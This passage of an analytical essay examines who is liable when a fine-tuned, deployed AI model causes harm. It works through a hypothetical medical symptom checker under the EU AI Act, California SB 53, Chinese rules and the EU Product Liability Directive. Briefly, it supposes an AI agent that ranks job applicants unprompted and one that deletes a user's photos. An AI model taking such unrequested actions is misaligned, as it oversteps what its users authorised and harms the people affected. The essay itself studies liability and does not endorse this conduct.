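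This is a good reason to exempt fine-tuners from the duties for systemic risk, which require expert testing and constant monitoring, but a weaker reason to exempt them from the ordinary duties. To meet the ordinary duties, B would need only a description of the fine-tuning, a copyright policy and a summary of the medical data, most of which a careful company would have anyway.

The Commission could also apply its own test more flexibly. The one-third threshold is only an indication, and the formal test is whether the change was significant. A small fine-tune that gave a model new hacking skills could meet that test. However, in its answers to common questions, the Commission describes the exceptional cases as those above one third, so a fine-tuner who relied on those answers would not expect to become a provider below that threshold.

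Even a perfect measure of significance would probably not cover B. The test concerns generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and a medical fine-tune that recommends the wrong dose may change none of them by much. If B had specialised the model so narrowly that it could do little else, it might no longer be a general-purpose model. The model rules therefore do little to help the French patient in this case, but product liability law has its own test for when a modifier counts as a manufacturer.

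*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes two proposals for measuring the change itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues would compare the model's behaviour before and after the change, directly or through substitute measures. Hacker and Holweg would sort changes by type, counting minor fine-tuning and new instructions as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning or training on human feedback as substantial. Sun and colleagues object that sorting changes this way only moves the uncertainty, because someone still has to decide when fine-tuning is major.

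Hacker and colleagues combine the two approaches. They want the legislature to write a counterpart to Article 25 for general-purpose models, so that companies no longer have to rely on guidelines. One third of the original compute would remain a useful indicator of substantial modification. Below that threshold, companies could still have to check whether their change had materially worsened the model's risks, for example because the new data were biased. B would then have to compare the two versions' medical answers, which would cost little compared with a training run of 10^23 FLOP. B would be judging its own work, and could dispute what counts as "materially" worse. Still, only this proposal would clearly have required B to look for the fault that injured the patient.

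### How California counts compute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, sets one fixed threshold for frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads the threshold as cumulative.

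Later fine-tuning can therefore turn a model into a frontier model without necessarily making the fine-tuner a frontier developer, and only frontier developers have duties. The California Legislature defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that the person's own computing must exceed 10^26 operations.

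Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26 on its own, so on this reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on its risks. If a single company had done both runs, it would have all the duties.

A court could read the law differently. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run, so computation that someone else paid for might count toward a fine-tuner's total. Under that reading, a person who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer. This fits badly with the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

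On either reading, the law does not cover the symptom checker. A's model is below a third of the Californian threshold, and B would have had to add more than 7 × 10^25 FLOP to make it a frontier model. The law is also about catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. If B had fine-tuned A's model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, it would have had all the EU's duties for systemic risk but none under this Californian law.

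The law does cover changes that frontier developers make themselves. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million set their own test for whether a modification is substantial, which they must explain in their safety frameworks. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The legislature also recognised that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

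### Where the model ends and the system begins

A rule for people who modify models can work only if everyone agrees on what counts as part of the model. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model. Sun and colleagues looked for definitions in 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. Most official definitions derived from those of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, which broadened its concept of a model between 2019 and 2024 and so blurred the line between model and system. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system, so it did not design that definition to decide who is responsible.

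Sun and colleagues propose a simple boundary between model and system for today's neural networks. The model consists of its trained weights and its architecture, meaning the exact calculations that use those weights to turn an input into an output. The system consists of one or more models, an interface for their inputs and outputs, and whatever else the developer connects to them.

Under this definition, B and C changed the model because both altered its weights. A fine-tuner also changes the model if it leaves the original weights alone but adds an adapter, which is a small set of trained weights. The instructions D wrote and the medical database it connected are not trained weights, so they are part of the system. Filters are a borderline case because some are fixed rules and others are trained.

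The boundary is easy to apply and matches how engineers build these products. But as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't specify how large a change must be before the modifier becomes a provider. It also sorts changes by where they are made, not by how much harm they can do. One sentence in D's instructions could make the symptom checker more dangerous than all of B's training did, and D would still not count as having modified the model.

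Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court found that the parts the developers had built around the model had elicited the material, and it held the developers responsible rather than the model's maker.

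## The case for holding the company that puts the system to use responsible

The same model can write advertising copy or recommend drug doses. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong in each job, only the wrong doses are likely to kill anyone. On this view, risk depends mainly on use, so the company that chooses the use should answer for the harm. B trained its model for medical advice, but D offered it to the public with no doctor in between.

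D also knows things that A, B and C cannot, such as who its users are, how ill they tend to be and which drugs their pharmacies sell. It can test the whole symptom checker on realistic questions and, if the answers are bad, restrict it or keep it off the market. Unlike A, D can't object that it did not foresee this use.

### High-risk uses and Article 25

The AI Act's rules for systems largely follow this view. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, describes them as rules for developers and deployers "regarding specific uses of AI". The strictest rules apply to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment (software that sorts CVs, for example). Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices. An AI system falls into this second group if it is the product or a safety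 component of it, and the product needs an outside assessment. D's symptom checker probably belongs here, because EU law usually requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before the system goes on the market. A company that only uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone to oversee it. D built the symptom checker, so it is the provider from the start.

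The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three acts that turn a company into the provider of a system that somebody else has already put on the market.

| Act | Status of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Putting one's own name or trademark on it | Already high-risk | A staffing agency sells another firm's CV-ranking software under its own brand |
| Substantially modifying it | High-risk before and after | An employer adds video analysis to its CV-ranking software |
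| Changing its intended purpose | Becomes high-risk through the change | A company turns a general assistant into a CV-ranking tool |

A company that only adds its name to a system can agree by contract that someone else will carry the duties. None of the three tests in Article 25 depends on how much computation was used, so the article can apply to a company that never changed the model's weights and that the one-third rule for models would not cover.

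### A recruiting tool and an office assistant

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a purpose listed in Annex III, even though it has changed nothing inside the assistant.

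Another company licenses the same assistant for all its employees. The personnel department still ranks candidates by hand, but some staff ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and others have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this company has changed the assistant's purpose. He has the same doubt about university teachers who have an assistant draft exam questions and model answers but grade the students themselves.

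A strict reading has some merit, because a summary that leaves out a candidate's degree can lose them the job as surely as a low rank can. But if every such summary counted as high-risk, a large share of employers with a chat assistant would need a conformity assessment, and many would not know it. The Act partly addresses this by letting a provider treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception might cover plain summaries, but it is harder to apply to side-by-side comparisons, which come close to ranking.

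The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose tool, not its maker, sets the intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems could still place some responsibility on the maker. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), an important factor in the guidelines is whether a general-purpose system clearly excludes high-risk uses. A maker that advertises its assistant for every office task, with no exclusions, would then have a weaker claim that only its customer intended it for recruiting.

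### Changes to a system that is already high-risk

Under the Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law treats the modified system as new and requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning from its users.

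In another of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys software that has passed an assessment for use in ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges video recordings. Unless the assessment already covered these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

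Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Each could change who gets an interview. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one, and the retailer might notice only that the rankings had changed.

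Whether a customer becomes the provider therefore depends largely on how the vendor wrote the original assessment. If it covered a wide range of settings and jobs, customers can adjust the software freely. A narrow assessment is cheaper for the vendor, but a customer that changes a single setting may then become the provider. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, and it lets vendors pass duties on to companies that know less about the software.

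He also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. This would handle gradual change better than the one-third rule for models does, because the authorities can compare the updated system with its original assessment. A general-purpose assistant has no such assessment, so nobody can measure its drift this way.

### The duty to help the new provider

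When a company becomes the provider under Article 25, the earlier provider stops being responsible for that specific system under the Act. It must still help the company that takes over. The original Act required it to share necessary information and give reasonable technical access, without much detail. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adds that this help must include, where relevant:

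- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The recruiting company could therefore ask the earlier provider whether the assistant is known to favour some groups of applicants, and request access to a fixed version to test. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

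Article 25 separately requires anyone who supplies a part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the list of such parts, which already included tools, services and components. Schnurr had already read "components" as including models, but model makers can no longer dispute that the duty covers models.

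Both changes follow a plan that European Parliament officials provisionally agreed in March, according to *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026). They wanted to extend cooperation to makers of general-purpose models and penalise companies that refused to cooperate.

The final law does make refusal punishable, because it lists the earlier provider's duty and the suppliers' duty among the obligations that carry fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026), the same as for makers of general-purpose models. Large companies again face the higher of the two amounts, while small and medium-sized ones face the lower, so the limit is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million.

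National authorities supervise most systems. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office supervises those whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, made the underlying model. If the recruiting company complained that the assistant's maker would not help, one authority might investigate the maker while another examined the recruiting tool.

### Providers that forbid high-risk use

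An earlier provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception fits only the third act in the table, where the system was not high-risk before. The Act does not require the ban to appear in a particular place or the provider to back it up with technical barriers, so a line in the terms of use might be enough.

If the assistant's terms forbid ranking job applicants and the recruiting company does it anyway, that company still becomes the provider. It then has all the duties of a provider but no right to the earlier provider's help. The new fines give providers more reason to impose such bans, because a provider that has opted out cannot be punished for failing to cooperate. As a result, an amendment meant to help downstream companies could leave some of them with less help than before.

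It is doubtful whether a ban also frees the provider from the separate duty on suppliers, since the paragraph on that duty has no such exception. Schnurr raised the question in June, while the final text was still going through the legislature. Parliament and the Council then adopted new versions of both paragraphs but put the exception in only one, so on the wording alone the supplier's duty still applies.

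Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a narrower reading. Suppliers would have the duty only if they had a direct contract with the high-risk provider about that system, and a clear ban would be evidence that no such contract existed. A supplier that marketed its product for high-risk uses, or knew of such a use and accepted it, could not rely on the ban. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow duty, were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which both of Schnurr's papers appeared. But the proposal also has a practical basis, because an AI agent may use a search engine or another web service whose operator does not know it is serving a high-risk system.

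In the symptom checker example, D downloaded C's weights without a contract, so under Schnurr's proposal C owes D nothing. But read literally, the Act requires C to make a written agreement with D, a company C may never have heard of. C could not rely on the exception for open-source suppliers if its model is still general-purpose.

### Agents and connected hospital systems

Article 25 assumes that somebody decides to change a system's purpose. But an AI agent can take on a high-risk task without anyone making that decision. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and personnel files and asks it to fill next week's 10 interview slots. There are 200 applicants, so the agent ranks them. The company didn't ask for a ranking, and the agent's maker didn't sell it as a recruiting tool.

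Schnurr thinks Article 25 is badly suited to such cases. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines extend a principle of high-risk classification to interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That may settle whether the rules apply, but not who becomes the provider. Those who favour holding the deployer responsible would hold the employer responsible here, because it connected the agent to the applicants' files and could have withheld them. The case against the employer is weaker if the maker knew that its agents tended to take on such tasks and did not warn anyone.

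Schnurr's other hard case is a hospital that buys four systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its score influences a second system, which advises on anaesthetic doses, and a ward alarm, which reacts to smaller changes in patients with high scores. A fourth system uses the alarm's output to help allocate beds. Each system has passed its own assessment.

The vendor of the risk estimator then releases a planned update that makes the estimator more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the alarm becomes more sensitive above a score of 20%, and the update lowers one patient's score from 24% to 17%. The new score may well be more accurate, but the alarm's vendor chose the 20% threshold using the old scores. The patient now gets the less sensitive setting, although neither the patient's condition nor the alarm has changed.

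Probably nobody has made a substantial modification, since the vendor planned its update and the other vendors did nothing. The hospital connected the systems and is the only party that can see the whole chain, so it could require a test of the alarm before it accepts any update to the estimator. This is a strong argument for making the hospital responsible for that, but Article 25 doesn't clearly assign it this responsibility. The hospital would also need its vendors to tell it about updates in advance.

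### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruiting, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which probably include the symptom checker. The amendment postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

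Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If D launches the symptom checker in July 2028 and leaves its design alone, the high-risk rules will not apply to it, though medical device law will. This exemption rewards companies for launching early and putting off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to justify limiting some of the Act's duties, so D's obligations could still shrink.

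The guidance is late as well. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the draft guidelines on classification appeared on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 June. Under *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. It has announced both in a list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt, gives no date for the Article 25 guidance. Companies designing products for 2028 have to guess which changes will make them providers.

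### China's rule for services to the public

China also puts the main duties on the company that offers the service, but uses a different test. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

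The service provider is legally responsible as a producer of online content, much as if it had written the answers itself. When the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating that content, remove it, correct the fault (for example, by further training) and report the matter to the authorities. It must also use base models from lawful sources. If a service could influence public opinion, it needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities.

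If D offered the symptom checker in Shanghai, it would be the responsible provider there. A would have the same duties for any chatbot or API it ran for the Chinese public, but probably not just for publishing weights. In the EU, A has duties as the maker of a general-purpose model even if it offers no service. A recruiting tool that an employer uses only internally is high-risk in the EU, but the Chinese measures probably do not cover it, because the employer offers no service to the public.

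A weakness of this approach is that the company using a system may not control the underlying model. In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its website had generated pictures of Ultraman, a copyrighted Japanese superhero. The company accessed the image model through another firm's API. The rights holder also wanted Ultraman removed from the training data, but the court refused to order this because the company had not trained the model. The court could still make the company block certain requests.

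### Companies that cannot inspect or repair the model

Many deployers rent a model they cannot inspect, and they usually cannot see the logs on the supplier's computers either. Schnurr cites several observers who conclude that in complicated supply chains, the provider of a high-risk system cannot fully comply with the Act on its own. Holding such a company responsible anyway may punish it for someone else's mistake.

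Supporters of deployer responsibility reply that the information duties solve this problem. Schnurr lists what suppliers might share, including known risks, the scope of their tests, gaps in the training data, conditions in which performance drops, and later updates and incidents. Such information can be enough for a company to act on even if it cannot retrain the model. If D learned that the model confuses doses for adults and children, it could block questions about children's medicines the same day.

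D can also test the finished product without seeing inside the model, but rare faults make this expensive. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in *n* answers, a tester needs to check about 3 × *n* answers, or 30,000 for a fault that occurs once in 10,000. A doctor who spent two minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours. Every small company that built on the model would have to repeat this work, whereas B could do most of it once and share the results.

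The information duties work best in a short chain of companies linked by contracts. D has no contract with C, and C may know nothing about A's training data. Schnurr would let each supplier pass information to its own customer, but the Act refers only to agreements with the provider of the high-risk system, and a chain of anonymous downloads has no contracts. Sharing information also can't reveal a fault that nobody has found, and some suppliers will refuse to reveal security weaknesses or details of their data. Schnurr suggests that they could give these to an authority or a trusted third party instead, though Article 25 provides no separate legal basis for either.

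Even so, D can choose a better-documented model, pay a supplier for support, or decide not to offer medical advice at all. If D cannot find out whether the symptom checker is safe, it has a good reason not to launch it, and a rule that holds D responsible adds a financial one. The drawback is that small companies may leave medicine and recruiting to large ones that can afford the tests or that make the models themselves.

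## The case for letting the injured person claim from any of them

The French patient got a wrong answer on a phone and now has a hospital bill, and the four companies could argue for years about who was at fault. On this view, the patient should be able to collect full compensation from any company that is liable, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

The companies are better placed to do that. They have the records, they can insure themselves, and they choose whose models to build on, while the patient chose only an app. Under joint and several liability, the companies also bear the risk that one of them goes bankrupt.

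### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive, adopts this view. Liability is strict, so the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the patient's phone or on a server. The text names AI systems as an example and treats anyone who counts as their provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small software firms, that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product.

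Information still isn't a product, so a reader can't use these rules against the publisher of an e-book that gives a wrong dose. D might argue that its symptom checker also only gave information, but that seems weak, because the checker is a program that worked out an answer for this patient, and the directive is meant for harm that software causes by running. A's version of the argument is slightly better, since A published only a file of weights and the exclusion extends to "the mere source code of software". But a component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", and the weights shape every answer the product gives, so courts will probably treat them as a component.

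A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including careless use, so D has to allow for frightened users who leave out some of their symptoms. A notice that the app does not replace a doctor can't make a defective app safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

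### The companies the patient can sue

D is the manufacturer of the symptom checker because it developed the product and put its name on it. It is liable for the whole product, including any defective model it built in. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective, which could apply to A, B and C. Suppose, however, that A and B publish their models as part of their business, while C posted its merge as a hobby. C then falls under the exemption for non-commercial open-source software.

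A company is not liable merely for being in the chain. To claim from D, the patient must prove that the symptom checker was defective. The directive spares the patient from having to identify the faulty part only in this claim. To claim from A, the patient must prove that A's own model was defective and made the symptom checker defective. The claims against A and B are most useful if D cannot pay.

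No contract can limit what a liable company owes the patient, and national law cannot cap the amount. A clause in D's terms of use saying that people rely on the answers at their own risk has no effect on a claim under the directive. D's liability stays the same if an outsider contributed to the harm, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the app. A court may reduce the compensation if the patient was partly at fault.

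### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the first manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If EU or national safety rules define a substantial modification for that kind of product, their definition applies. Otherwise a change must meet both of these conditions:

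- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

This test doesn't depend on computation, so B can't rely on the small size of its training run. B turned a general model into one that gives medical advice, which created a new danger of wrong doses. If A's risk assessment did not foresee medical fine-tunes, B has made a substantial modification. The Commission's one-third criterion probably doesn't change this, because it comes from non-binding guidelines on another law.

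If A foresaw medical fine-tunes, the first condition fails, no matter how dangerous B made the model. That result is odd, but it may not help B much, because B developed a model and published it under its own name, and either of those can make it a manufacturer.

The words "outside the manufacturer's control" are harder to apply. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls any modification that it authorises or consents to, and A's licence allows everyone to modify its weights. If that amounts to consent, B's fine-tuning took place within A's control, and A could not defend itself by showing that the fault arose after release. The preamble protects manufacturers that merely fail to prohibit an add-on, but A's licence grants permission. A court might still hesitate to find that A controlled a training run that A did not know about.

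### Defences

A company can escape liability by proving one of several defences. A could show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. As component makers, A and B could also show that the defect came from the design of D's product, for example if D had instructed the model to recommend a dose even when its answer was uncertain.

A defence specific to modifiers frees them from liability if they prove that the defect concerns a part of the product that their modification did not affect. This suits physical goods. A workshop that replaces a washing machine's motor can show that the door lock that failed was the original one. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout a network, so B may have no unaffected part to point to. B's best evidence would come from asking A's original model the patient's question. If that model recommended the same wrong dose, the fault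 probably predated B's training, but the court would have to accept unchanged behaviour as an unchanged "part".

A company is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so this defence would not cover a fault that an established test would have revealed, even if no one in the chain had run the test. Member states may drop the defence in some circumstances, and Finland's draft law omits it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey by lawyers at Covington & Burling.

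### Updates after release

Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product reaches the market. They lose this defence for software within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can supply updates, directly or through someone else. If D launches a safe symptom checker in January and an update in March introduces a fault, D is liable. D is also liable if the product lacks an update needed to keep it safe, unless D supplied the update and the patient failed to install it.

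The European Parliament and Council give the example of a television that its manufacturer presents as including a video app, although the buyer must download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective, both companies are liable. A deployer that rents a model through an API is in a similar position to the television manufacturer. The model's maker may replace the model overnight, and the deployer is liable for the new version as well as the old one.

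The patient has three years to sue from the date they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If D launched the symptom checker in 2027 and substantially modified it in 2031, patients could bring claims over the modified version until 2041.

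### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. D would then have to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, and might have to put it into a form a non-specialist can follow. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets.

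The order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. D has never seen A's training data, so a patient who sues only D will not get that data through the order. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The company that is easiest to sue may have the least to disclose about the model.

The patient can also benefit from presumptions, which the defendant may rebut.

| What has happened or what the patient shows | What the court presumes |
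|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
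| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A symptom checker that recommends a hundred tablets at once might qualify, but a plausible, mistaken diagnosis probably would not. A patient given such a diagnosis would need the last presumption, which the legislators wrote with machine learning in mind. The patient would only have to argue that proof is excessively difficult and show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

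This comes close to making D prove that its product was safe. The European Parliament and Council insist that they have not reversed the burden of proof, and formally they are right, since the patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. How much this requirement matters in practice will depend on how readily judges find a case excessively difficult to prove.

### Who bears the €100,000

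Suppose the court orders D to pay the patient €100,000, and D pays. D can then seek recourse from any other company liable for the same damage. The directive leaves each company's share to national law. If a court later puts D's share at 40%, B's at 40% and A's at 20%, D should get back €60,000, but the amount it recovers depends on whether A and B pay.

| What happens | B pays D | A pays D | D bears |
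|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies pay | €40,000 | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| D has validly waived recourse against B | €0 | €20,000 | €80,000 |
| A is out of reach, and national law leaves its share with D | €40,000 | €0 | €60,000 |
| A is out of reach, and national law divides its share equally between B and D | €50,000 | €0 | €50,000 |
| B is bankrupt and A is out of reach | €0 | €0 | €100,000 |

The patient keeps the full €100,000 in every row. If D were bankrupt as well, the patient might get nothing, although member states may set up compensation funds for such cases.

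The second row reflects a special rule for small software makers. A company that builds software into its product has no recourse against the software's maker if the maker was a small enterprise when it released the software and the company waived that right by contract. Small generally means fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a start-up that belongs to a large laboratory would not qualify. In the symptom checker case, D downloaded its model from C and has no negotiated contract with B, so B would have to rely on a waiver in its licence, and that waiver might not bind D.

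Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because existing contract law already allows such agreements.

To recover €20,000 from A through recourse, D has to prove that A's model was defective, which the patient did not have to do. The court may have presumed that the symptom checker was defective because a defect was likely and proof was too difficult, but national law may not give D the same presumptions against A. If an expert would charge €30,000 to examine the models, D has no reason to try. If 500 patients were injured, A's share would be €10 million, and the examination would be well worth the money.

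For single injuries, then, joint and several liability may work much like a rule that the deployer pays. That is still good for the patient, but it does less for prevention, because A has little reason to correct a fault if nobody ever makes it pay.

Base model makers have the opposite complaint. If A's model was defective, the patient could skip D and demand all €100,000 from A, although A's share was only 20%. A would then have to pursue D and B for the rest. Lawyers will tend to choose the richest defendant, and A could face claims over products it did not know existed. The rule is harsh on A, but it applies only after the patient has shown that A's own model was defective, and A can recover the other shares more easily than a patient can.

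### Harms that count

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss or corruption of data. Januschewsky points out that the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used for work even in part. Whether they can claim for pain and suffering depends on national law.

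Lost money counts if it follows from one of these harms. If the wrong dose keeps the patient off work for three months, the lost wages are part of the claim. But if an applicant loses a job because CV-ranking software left out a degree, the loss is purely financial and does not count. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are also not grounds for a claim by themselves, though other laws may provide one.

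The exclusion of financial loss matters more as people let AI agents handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses themselves. If a defective agent sends €5,000 to the wrong account, the directive gives the customer no claim against the agent's maker, although the customer can claim the cost of recovering family photos that the agent deletes if there is no backup.

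### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, because a directive does not apply directly. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) tracked all 27 countries' progress in late summer. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. At least four countries, including Germany, had finished by early December.

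| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by late summer, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

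Slovakia and the Netherlands were heading for adoption in the autumn. Austria published a draft in October, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

If a country is late in implementing the directive, its old law stays in place. A patient normally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, so a French court could read the word "product" to include software, but it would find it much harder to create the new presumptions this way. Someone who loses out because of the delay may be able to claim compensation from the state, but that means a second lawsuit.

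The Commission can also act against governments that miss deadlines. In September it sent formal notices over several other directives and gave the countries two months to respond (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). If the responses don't satisfy it, it can issue a reasoned opinion and then go to the Court of Justice. These steps put pressure on governments but don't help someone who has already been injured.

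Even where the new law is in force, it covers only products that reached the market after 8 December 2026. If A released its weights in 2025 and D launches the symptom checker in 2027, the new rules apply to D, but A can argue that the old rules still cover its component. The patient would then have to argue with A about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. This problem could arise with many of the base models now in use.

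The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so patients there might obtain the last presumption more easily. Denmark wants to keep a rule requiring distributors to prove they were not at fault. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether such differences are lawful.

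### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed the link between a company's breach of duty and the AI's output if the victim showed that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. Extra conditions would have applied to systems that were not high-risk.

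The proposal would have done little for the French patient, who can already claim without proving fault, but more for people whose losses the product rules exclude. For example, if an employer ignored a warning that its CV-ranking software was biased, a rejected applicant could have used the presumption in a claim under national law. Companies could also have used the presumption.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc attributes this to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave Parliament a different reason on 22 October 2026. He said the Commission had supported the proposal, but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight.

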